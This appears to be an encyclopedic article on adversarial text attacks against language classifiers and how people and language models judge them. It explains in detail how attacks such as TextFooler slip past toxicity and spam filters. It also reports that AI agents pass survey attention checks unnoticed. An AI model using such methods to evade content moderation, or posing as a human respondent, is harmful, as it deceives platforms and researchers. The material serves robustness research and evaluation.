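# Human-in-the-loop design and evaluation of adversarial text attacks on language models

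## What adversarial text is and where people enter the process

An adversarial text is one written or altered so that a language model misjudges it but people's judgment of it doesn't change. The attacked model, called the target model, may sort film reviews into positive and negative, filter spam, or screen social media posts for abuse. Some researchers make adversarial texts to find out what a real attacker could get past such a filter. Others use them to test how a model handles unusual wording, or as extra training data. In human-in-the-loop work, people help make the texts, judge them, or both.

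The idea came from computer vision, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier name the wrong object, while people still saw the right one. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang with the first such attack on neural networks that process text. A pixel value can shift by an amount too small for the eye to see, but text consists of separate characters, so a reader could see most changes, and a single new word may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

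### The two conditions

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library for running and comparing attacks. It gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rated a one-line film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", as positive with 99% confidence. When an attack program replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rated the review as negative with 100% confidence, although an ordinary reader takes both versions as praise.

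Write x for the original text, x′ for the altered one, f for the target model and h for the reader. The altered text is adversarial if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x).

In the example, f changes from positive to negative while h stays positive. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same.

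Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, proposed a definition of this form. They call h the oracle, meaning the process that produces the true labels for a task, and note that for image labelling it is often a group of human annotators. Earlier definitions left out the oracle and required only a changed output and a distance between x and x′ below some small bound ε, on the unstated assumption that such a small change could not alter the true label. Wang and colleagues explicitly required the oracle to give x and x′ the same label. They also bounded the distance, but measured it on the features that matter to the oracle instead of on the raw input.

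The assumption that small changes preserve the true label fails easily in text. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses the label a reader would give. If the reader's label h changes but the model's output f does not, the failure is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial text, where f changes and h stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls such cases invariance adversarial examples and shows that a trade-off between the two kinds of failure arises once small changes can alter the true label.

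Even an edit that preserves a text's meaning can change its correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning of a passage but change its correct label. The function h therefore depends on the task, so an edited text can be adversarial for one task but have a new correct label in another.

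No program can compute h reliably for these tasks. If one could, nobody would need to train the classifier f, which approximates h from examples. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people are the oracle. They also assume that the oracle's answers are free of noise. Real readers disagree, so researchers usually measure h by asking several people and taking a vote or an average.

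That works for a finished set of texts but is hardly possible inside an automatic search, which may try thousands of candidates for one sentence. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes human measurement as inefficient and expensive, which is why attack designers use proxies. The simplest proxies count the characters or words that have changed. Others pass both versions through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and accept the change if the two lists are similar enough. Morris and colleagues argue that only human judgements can settle the threshold for "enough". The encoder is also a language model that makes errors, so a search can find texts that mislead the check as well as the target. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines this weakness by attacking the constraints directly.

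### Levels of change and access to the model

Researchers usually sort perturbations, the changes made to the original text, by the size of the unit that changes. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) uses the common three-level scheme:

- At the character level, the attacker alters spellings or substitutes characters that look alike.
- At the word level, the attacker replaces, adds, removes or reorders words.
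- At the sentence level, the attacker rephrases the whole text and tries to keep its meaning.

A fourth level is visual layout, where an attack may keep the words the same but change their spacing, emphasis or position on the page. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) study such attacks on content moderation in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*.

Each level affects readers differently. A misspelt word looks wrong, but most people correct it without effort, and a spellchecker can too. A synonym doesn't look like an error, but it may change the meaning. A paraphrase changes so much of the wording that readers can compare little except the meaning. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* distinguishes attacks that aim for visual similarity, where the new text looks almost like the original, from attacks that aim for semantic similarity, where it means the same.

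Papers disagree about how visible character changes are. *Modeling the Attack* says they are often imperceptible, whereas *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) says people detect them easily and excludes them from its study for that reason. These descriptions can both be right, because character changes include look-alike letters as well as ordinary typing errors.

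Attackers differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to some or all of the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which changes will move the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. An output may be only a decision to pass or reject the text, or it may include a confidence score, which the attacker can use to see whether a change has helped a little.

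Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that an attacker on a real platform sees only the classifier's decision. They tested five published attack methods under that condition against a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. Most of the methods needed hundreds of queries per text, and one averaged more than 5,000 on a collection of news articles. Few platforms would let a single user submit that many queries.

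### Author, selector, judge

Morris and colleagues divide an automatic attack into four components: a goal function that checks whether the output has changed as desired, a set of constraints on the altered text, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them. People can replace or inform any of these components. In the published work, they have three roles.

People can act as authors, writing the adversarial text themselves. Participants in *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) wrote questions that people could answer but a particular question-answering system got wrong. They saw the system's predictions and an interpretation of them as they wrote, and used these to revise their questions. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) gave people a task closer to that of attack programs: changing words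 to flip a classifier's label while respecting explicit validity constraints. People needed only a handful of queries, where the programs might need thousands, and produced texts of similar quality. An author estimates h at every step by reading the text. But this is one person's estimate, and that person already knows what the text should say, so other readers still have to check it.

People who act as selectors or guides steer a search that a program carries out. In a 2018 method by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, as summarised in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the program generates paraphrases of a sentence until the model's prediction changes or the paraphrase drifts too far from the original. It generalises the successful changes into replacement rules, such as "which" for "what" before a noun, discards rules that do not preserve meaning, and keeps a small set that covers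 many cases without repetition. A person then picks out the remaining rules that count as bugs in the model. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a case study on Tibetan script, includes human choices and annotation in a longer pipeline, from constructing the target model to evaluating its robustness. People can also guide the search in advance, as when Yang and colleagues used a user study to narrow their program's options.

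People who act as judges read the finished texts and say what label they would give them, whether anything looks wrong, or what they think the message is. Some studies use a few annotators, while Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people. An attack success rate calculated only from the model's outputs will include a text that fools the classifier but also changes the label a reader would give it. Judges can overturn that success because the text meets only one of the two conditions.

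### Two goals behind the word "imperceptible"

In much of the literature, adversarial changes must be imperceptible. For text, this can mean either that readers must not notice any change or that they must still understand the message, even if the tampering is obvious. A student who disguises a copied essay needs to meet the first requirement, because the teacher must believe the essay is the student's own work. Someone who posts an insult in a form that a filter will miss needs to meet only the second, so an odd spelling is acceptable as long as the target understands the insult.

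These goals call for different measurements. Noticeability measures whether readers detect an alteration, and the recognition rate is the share of readers who understand the intended message. A text can do well on one and badly on the other. A fluent sentence with a poorly chosen synonym may lose its intended meaning without making readers suspicious, while a line full of visible gaps may still be easy to understand, even though it was obviously altered.

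In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the threat model should determine which requirement applies. A threat model is an explicit account of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Writing mainly about images, they found that most papers on defences did not set out a threat model and assumed an attacker who makes a small change to a randomly chosen input. They set out five possible rules for what an attacker may submit and looked for a realistic case of each.

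| Rule | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell the altered input from the given original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The content of the given original survives, however visible the change | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The input looks or sounds genuine to people | A hidden command to a voice assistant inside an innocent-sounding advertisement |
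| Content-constrained input | The input carries a certain payload and may be made from scratch | Email spam |
| Unconstrained input | The system makes the desired error | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing match shows why the reader's position matters. Viewers of the illegal stream want the attack to succeed and will put up with crude cropping, so in effect they collude with the attacker. In other cases, the reader is someone the attacker must get past, or a bystander with no stake in the outcome. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. No measure of distance between two inputs can capture these factors.

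Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest known defence for a standard set of handwritten digits. It had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. They altered only the background, without trying to be subtle, and left each digit readable. The defence failed every time, which showed that robustness under one rule about what an attacker may change did not predict robustness under another.

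Morris and colleagues applied this approach to text. They name four constraints that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose: preserving meaning, staying grammatical, overlapping closely with the original in its characters, and avoiding suspicion. Suspicion depends on the setting, so a sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. An illegally copied PDF does not need to avoid suspicion at all, because its readers know that someone has altered the file and do not care as long as the meaning is intact.

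Chen and colleagues go further and call imperceptibility an unnecessary restriction in security research. An attacker who wants to spread abuse has to get past the detector and convey the abusive meaning, but has no reason to hide the change from the recipient. They therefore prioritize attack success, validity and few queries over small edits and fluent wording.

Their human evaluation supports the ranking. For each attack method, three annotators compared 100 altered texts per task with the originals and scored how much of the harmful meaning survived, from 0 for none to 2 for all of it. One attack, designed to keep its changes inconspicuous by replacing words with plausible alternatives, fooled the classifier on 57% and 40% of the texts in two collections of toxic language. However, its average validity score for that task was 0.35, meaning that most of the harmful meaning was lost. Attacks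 with cruder, more visible changes scored between 1.03 and 1.98. The annotators could consult the originals, which ordinary recipients cannot, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for all the methods, but the gap is still wide.

There are good reasons to keep an imperceptibility constraint in some research. One is that if changes are small enough, an evaluator can assume that the altered input keeps the original's label, and can test a model on thousands of new inputs without asking people to label them. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, defends work on small changes as basic research that may later prove useful for security. Chen and colleagues also accept that small changes matter when the texts are to serve as training data.

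The other part concerns attacks that depend on the reader's trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a phishing email in awkward English, or a fake news story with garbled names, is no real threat even if it passes every filter, because readers will not believe it. They want adversarial texts to be valid and also natural, meaning that people should take them for human writing. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read fluently, and they sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with their first priorities. Gilmer and colleagues add that a less conspicuous attack is easier to deny and may stay in use longer.

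The disagreement is therefore mostly about which reader to consider, and a single text may have several. On many platforms, human moderators review the cases that the automated system cannot settle. A visibly altered insult may reach its target easily, but a moderator may still notice the alteration.

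## Measuring what readers notice and understand

User studies of adversarial text rely on six kinds of question, which measure different things.

| Task for the reader | Does the reader see the original? | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a label, such as positive or negative | No | Validity |
| Decide whether a person wrote the text or a computer altered it | No | Naturalness |
| Mark the altered words | No | Noticeability, word by word |
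| Rate the meaning on a scale | Only when rating how much of it has survived | Clarity, or preservation of meaning |
| Choose the more readable of two versions | No | Relative legibility or ease of recognition |
| Type out the message | No | Recognition rate |

### What the answers mean

Dyrmishi and colleagues used most of these formats in one online questionnaire. In the first part, each participant read ten short reviews one at a time, five altered and five original. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, said whether it was grammatical, rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who answered "computer-altered" then marked the suspicious words. In the second part, participants saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the program had changed in each, and had to pick exactly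 that many. In the third part, they saw the same four texts side by side with the originals and judged whether the changes had introduced grammar errors and how much of the meaning had survived.

The label question measures validity, but readers sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels even on unaltered text. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original reviews. An attack that never changed a reader's judgment would therefore score about 89%, which is the baseline for altered texts.

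Asking readers whether a computer altered a text measures noticeability indirectly, because they may blame a computer for a sentence that a person wrote badly or mistake a clumsy substitution for a human error. Asking them to mark the altered words gives more precise information, but the result depends on how many words they may mark, since someone who marked every word would find all the changes. If readers must pick exactly n words from a text of N, random picks will find n/N of the altered words on average, or 10% for 4 picks from 40 words.

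Ratings on a scale have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. For example, "almost clear" may be closer to "very clear" than to "barely clear", so an average rating is only a rough summary. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore compared ratings with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the ratings from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 2. Yang and colleagues avoided this in the first round of their user study by showing participants two versions of the same hidden message and asking which was easier to recognise. They could also answer that both were equally easy, that neither text contained anything harmful, or that they could not tell.

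In the second round, participants saw one text at a time and said whether they had recognised all, some or none of the harmful content. Those who answered "all" or "some" then typed what they had found. The self-reports were unreliable. Some people who claimed partial recognition typed the whole sentence, while others who claimed full recognition typed only its most offensive words. A few repeated text from the survey question. The researchers used software to compare the typed answers with the hidden sentence, then corrected the categories by hand. A recognition rate checked this way is much better evidence of understanding than participants' own claims.

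### Ranking versions from pairwise choices

The simplest way to summarise pairwise choices, used by Yang and colleagues, is to divide the number of times readers chose a version by the number of times it appeared. This figure depends partly on the versions it was paired with, so a mediocre version scores well if it mostly appears beside bad ones. Random pairing evens this out only when each version appears many times.

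The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It gives each version i a positive strength s_i and sets the probability that readers prefer i to j at

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

In an invented example, readers find version A easier to read than version B in 15 of 20 trials, and B easier than C in 12 of 20. A's strength is then 3 times B's (15/5), and B's is 1.5 times C's (12/8). Only the ratios matter, so setting C's strength at 1 makes B's 1.5 and A's 4.5. Although nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A would win 4.5 / (4.5 + 1) of the time, or about 82%.

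When readers have compared many versions with one another, no set of strengths will match every observed ratio exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If w_ij is the number of times readers chose i over j, the program maximises the product of P(i beats j) raised to the power w_ij over all pairs.

If A wins 15 of 20 trials against B, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 53% to 89%, so 20 trials are too few to show whether its advantage is slight or large. The model also assumes that a single quality decides every comparison. If readers preferred A to B for its spacing, B to C for its colour and C to A for its size, no set of strengths would describe their choices. Ties need an extended version of the model or a rule for counting them.

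The strengths estimated from pairwise comparisons are also only relative. The text that wins every comparison may still be unreadable to half the audience, so Yang and colleagues needed a second round that measured recognition directly. Researchers also use pairwise choices to train models that predict the legibility of visually altered text.

### What readers know before they answer

Seeing the original text can change which attack looks worse. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested several attacks, including BERTAttack and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest replacement words. Participants who saw only the altered texts reported grammar errors least often for BERTAttack (23.7%) and most often for CLARE (53.8%). When participants also saw the originals and were asked whether the attack had added errors, the order reversed, with 55.4% for BERTAttack and 16.4% for CLARE. The texts and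 the wording of the question also differed between the two settings, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a ranking from one setting cannot stand in for a ranking from the other. A study of naturalness should not show the original, since recipients of a phishing email never see one, but participants do need it to judge whether an attack preserved the meaning. An automated grammar checker is not a substitute for readers, as it found errors in far fewer of the texts than they did.

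Participants found 52.38% of the altered words when they knew how many there were and 45.28% when they did not. The lower figure overstates how much readers notice, because participants had to mark words only in texts they already suspected. They suspected 60.33% of the altered texts. If we count them as finding nothing in the rest, participants who were not told the number found only about 27% of the altered words.

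Warnings can also affect what participants notice. Dyrmishi and colleagues first told participants that a program might have replaced some words, but did not mention synonyms. Yang and colleagues warned participants about harmful language, as research ethics required, and then asked them to look for it. They acknowledge that this may have made participants more vigilant than they would be in everyday use.

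To test whether the warning alone produced positive answers, Yang and colleagues ran two more surveys with the same warning but only harmless texts. In the first, 122 people made 2,440 yes-or-no judgments and wrongly reported harmful content in 2.74% of them. In the second, which used the paired layout of the main study, 125 people did so in 3.40% of 2,500 judgments. The warning alone therefore produced few positive answers. Surveys with only harmless texts cannot show how many people would notice a hidden message while scrolling through a feed with no reason to look for one, so Yang and colleagues describe their recognition rates as those of informed and attentive readers.

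### Baselines, checks and agreement

Studies that ask readers whether a text has been altered also need to include unaltered texts. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues correctly called 60.33% of the altered texts computer-altered, but they also said this of 21.43% of the original reviews, so some of their correct answers must have been guesses. If participants guessed "altered" 21.43% of the time when they noticed no alteration, they detected (0.6033 − 0.2143) / (1 − 0.2143), or about half, of the altered texts.

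Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer that a careless participant will miss, such as one that tells participants to select a particular option. Dyrmishi and colleagues accepted answers from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants, only if the participant had passed two such checks. Yang and colleagues rejected people who consistently answered within two or three seconds.

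Judges should not have written the texts or seen them before. Yang and colleagues recruited separate groups for their two rounds and barred people who had taken the computer version of the first survey from taking the smartphone version. Dyrmishi and colleagues made sure that nobody saw both an original text and its altered version in the first part of their questionnaire.

Studies that compare many versions need to guard against chance findings. Yang and colleagues compared 21 ways of presenting a message, which makes 210 pairs. Even if there were no real differences, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would produce about ten false positives on average. To limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%, they used the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/210, the next with 0.05/209, and so on, stopping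 at the first failure. The procedure does not correct for another problem, which is that the underlying tests treat each participant's 21 answers as if they came from different people.

When several people judge the same texts, researchers report how far they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, since two raters who nearly always say yes will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes, then

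κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 altered texts keeps its meaning, and agree on 84. If each says yes to 50 of the texts, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68. If each says yes to 90 of them, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.11.

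### Language models as judges

Researchers have also put the same questions to language models. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, tested this on news headlines that three word-replacement attacks had altered to mislead a topic classifier. They used 100 pairs of original and altered headlines for each attack. ChatGPT and three certified English teachers rated, from 1 to 5, how fluent each headline was and how much they agreed that the altered headline kept the original's meaning.

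| Headlines | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT | Meaning, teachers | Meaning, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 | 4.32 | not rated | 5.00 |
| TextFooler attack | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS attack | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE attack | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

The 5.00 comes from a check in which ChatGPT compared identical headlines. Like the teachers, ChatGPT rated altered headlines much worse than originals and BAE as the least damaging attack. It also rated PWWS as more fluent than TextFooler. The teachers' averages for those two attacks were level, although two of the three teachers also preferred PWWS. However, five of ChatGPT's six averages for altered headlines were higher than the teachers', by as much as 0.7 points. A researcher who accepted attacks with an average score above 3.5 would accept BAE using ChatGPT's ratings but reject it using the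 teachers'.

A model's ratings can match people's on average but differ on individual texts. Chiang and Lee tested this in a separate experiment with short stories, using another OpenAI model. They compared the model's ratings with the teachers' using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank items and runs from −1 to 1. Tau was between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the quality being rated and the kind of story. The teachers did not agree closely with one another either, especially about grammar. A model judge may be good enough to compare two attacks across hundreds of texts, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a single text is valid.

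Language models are attractive as raters because they cost less than people. Chiang and Lee paid a teacher $140 to rate 200 stories, while the best model available through OpenAI's API cost less than $5. They recommend using models for quick checks during development and human raters before a system goes into use.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, question whether correlation with human ratings is enough to validate such judges, because researchers collect those ratings inconsistently. For one widely used set of summaries, they found that some researchers had given the model a different definition of fluency from the one the human annotators received, or no definition, and had replaced the original five-point scale. They also cite evidence that models confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. This would be a serious fault in a judge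 of adversarial text, because an altered sentence may be fluent but have lost its original meaning.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these comparisons establishes how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. Because human annotators disagree with one another, it checks whether the model matches the group about as well as an individual member does. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

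1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. Numerical ratings and free text need other measures of closeness.
2. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, ρ_m, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, ρ_p. Ties count towards both.
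3. Choose an allowance ε for the money and effort that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the alternative is crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether ρ_m is significantly greater than ρ_p − ε. If it is, the model wins against that person.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

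In an invented example with 100 items, the model comes closer to the group 10 times, the person comes closer 12 times, and they tie 78 times, so ρ_m is 0.88 and ρ_p is 0.90. Although the model is slightly worse, it still wins easily with the allowance ε set at 0.2. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is just under 0.05, and if the results against two other annotators are similar, none of the three wins survives the correction. A model can therefore pass the test while being a little worse than a person, and the researcher decides how much worse is tolerable.

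Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of which consisted of adversarial texts. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. However, results varied within a single task. When rating summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and factual consistency. Passing on one question therefore does not justify using a model to answer another, and a study of adversarial text would have to run the test separately for validity and naturalness, on the kind of altered texts it examines.

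### Errors that judge and target share

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, rephrased questions to make a model give answers unsupported by the documents it was given. An attack counted only if a second language model judged the new question equivalent to the old one, meaning that each implied the other. To check this judge, two people applied the same criteria to 150 randomly chosen examples. The judge's kappa with them was 0.680 and 0.639, and their kappa with each other was 0.634. By this measure, the judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

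The judge was also far stricter than a comparison of sentence encodings, a simpler proxy for meaning that many attack programs use. In an experiment with one attack on two small models, candidates that passed the encoding comparison nearly always seemed to succeed. At every similarity threshold except the tightest, the judge rejected 85% to 100% of these apparent successes because the meaning had changed.

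Even so, average agreement on a random sample is a weak guarantee, because a search can exploit the judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a sentence encoder's. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, the original question asked for the best description of a disease that causes tumours in Tasmanian devils. Many readers would say the rewrite asks a different question, namely which "modern biological classification" best fits an organism that causes such tumours.

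In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) looked at how a judge's mistakes are distributed. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one intended as acceptable and the other not. Researchers use such pairs to test language models and usually ask native speakers to confirm that the sentence intended as acceptable is the better one. Tang and Qu had three recent models do this check: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna.

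About 20 people judged each of 348 English sentence pairs. The models chose the same sentence as the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, and a panel of five people did so 93% of the time. But at least half of the judges declined to support the intended answer in only 19 pairs, so a validator that approved everything would also have scored about 95%. When choosing between the two sentences, the models caught 9% to 20% of these doubtful pairs, whereas a single human judge caught 47%. The models caught more when asked to rate each sentence separately, but they also rejected many good pairs. The estimates are rough because there were only 19 doubtful pairs, and the planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive.

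The evidence about the good pairs that models rejected is stronger. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the English pairs and on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among pairs that people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main validating model had flagged than on those it had accepted. Removing the flagged pairs raised scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. The gap appeared for all 70 combinations of validator and tested model, and again in a Dutch replication whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, so the flagged pairs mainly affected absolute scores.

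If a judge of adversarial texts makes the same mistakes as the target model, it will tend to reject successful attacks as invalid, and the target will look more robust than it is. Tang and Qu studied grammar rather than deliberate attacks, so the size of the effect may differ for attacks. Their results still suggest that researchers should check a judge on the rare bad cases and on the texts that fooled the target, as well as on a random sample.

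### AI systems answering online surveys

Human panels have a related problem, because some of the readers may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that completes surveys on its own. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) note in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that current models pass nearly all the attention checks in such experiments. Their own agents used three small open models that run on a single machine, and all three passed every attention check, on both the text page and the image page, over 600 runs of a test survey. Attention checks don't screen out language models because they are meant to catch people who don't read the question, which a language model always does.

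Researchers disagree about whether this happens much in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person sends to a survey link, and agents that operate inside a recruitment panel with no human involved. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. To stay in a panel, an agent would also need a credible account history and a way past checks on devices and behaviour. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, and another has advised the company.

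Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded. In a trial, the study's detection tool recognised all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. In the main study, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests older scripted bots more than chatbots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool.

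Independent tests of detection are less reassuring. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) compares three uses of AI across three surveys. Detectors could identify answers that a model had written in full and some that it had only revised, but they did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey as an invented person. Adding behavioural cues from across a respondent's answers raised the average detection score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

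Ordinary studies also provide some evidence of AI-generated answers. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reports them in two surveys that recruited through Prolific, although the software used to check the answers estimates only the probability that each is AI-generated. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) reports that suspicious responses can pass both attention checks and checks for consistent personal details.

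In research on adversarial text, AI answers are worse than random noise because they blur the difference between people and models that the study is meant to measure. Suppose people understand 90% of a set of hidden messages and AI respondents understand only 10%. If 1% of the answers come from AI, the measured recognition rate is still 89%. At 16%, the share flagged on Mechanical Turk, it falls to 77%. An agent that can read a screenshot as well as a person would distort this rate less, but it might notice alterations that people overlook.

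Dishonest people may be a larger problem than bots. The researcher Leib Litman says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that many apparent bots are people abroad who speak little English and fill in surveys for money. Their answers would be of little use in a study that asks whether a sentence sounds natural.

Visual tests are one countermeasure. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) presents a test in which respondents identify a number in a video, and 181 of 182 managers recruited through Prolific did so. This shows the test is easy for people, but someone who passes it can still paste the remaining questions into a chatbot. Supervised sessions prevent this but limit the number of participants. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread the risk by recruiting 178 of their 378 participants through university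 networks and public announcements and the other 200 through Prolific.

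## How published attacks fare when people judge them

Developers of attacks usually report how often the target model changes its answer. That covers only the first condition for an adversarial text, and several groups have since asked people to judge whether attacks meet the second. All of them tested TextFooler, a word-substitution attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019).

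### How TextFooler changes a text

TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses the target model's confidence scores as well as its decisions. It works in five steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The larger the fall, the more important the word.
2. It takes the most important word, ignoring function words such as "the", and looks up possible synonyms. For this it uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together.
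3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that change the sentence too much, according to a sentence encoder.
5. If any candidate flips the model's label, it chooses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

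If F(x) is the model's confidence in the correct label for text x, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F(x) − F(x without w).

When deleting a word flips the label, the score also includes the new label's gain in confidence. In an invented example, a model is 97% confident that "a thoroughly enjoyable film" is positive. Its confidence drops to 95% without "thoroughly" and to 55% without "enjoyable". The importance scores are 0.02 and 0.42, so TextFooler starts with "enjoyable".

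Ranking words by importance makes the attack much more effective. On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Steps 2 to 4 stand in for a human reader, and each can go wrong. Many words have several senses, and the embeddings do not separate them. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a man "shows" ransom money to another man, and TextFooler chose "testify" as a synonym for "show". They also found grammatical errors and changes that matter only for some tasks. Replacing "kid" with "girl" hardly affects the sentiment of a review, but it affects whether one sentence follows from another.

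### What the developers' own judges found

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 film-review sentences and 100 examples from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether the second sentence follows from the first. Two native English speakers completed each task. Their labels for the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases for the reviews and 85% for the sentence pairs. The altered reviews scored 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, and the originals scored 4.22. The judges also rated each altered sentence as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs.

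These results suggest that TextFooler's changes do little harm, but two judges per task are too few to show how much readers differ. Most attack developers at the time used similarly small groups. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed earlier attack papers and found that, of those that reported the number of participants, only one had more than 20.

That exception was the paper on TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word replacements. Its developers showed 500 original and 500 altered texts, taken from long film reviews and online comments, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They collected 3,177 usable answers, about three per text, from 297 people. Participants gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything that looked wrong, and found 30.1% of the attack's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts.

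TextBugger's good result is believable, but it may not apply to attacks that only replace words, since readers easily correct the misspellings TextBugger introduces. The film reviews were also about 200 words long, so a reader who stumbled over a few words still had plenty of evidence about the reviewer's opinion.

### Tightening the constraints

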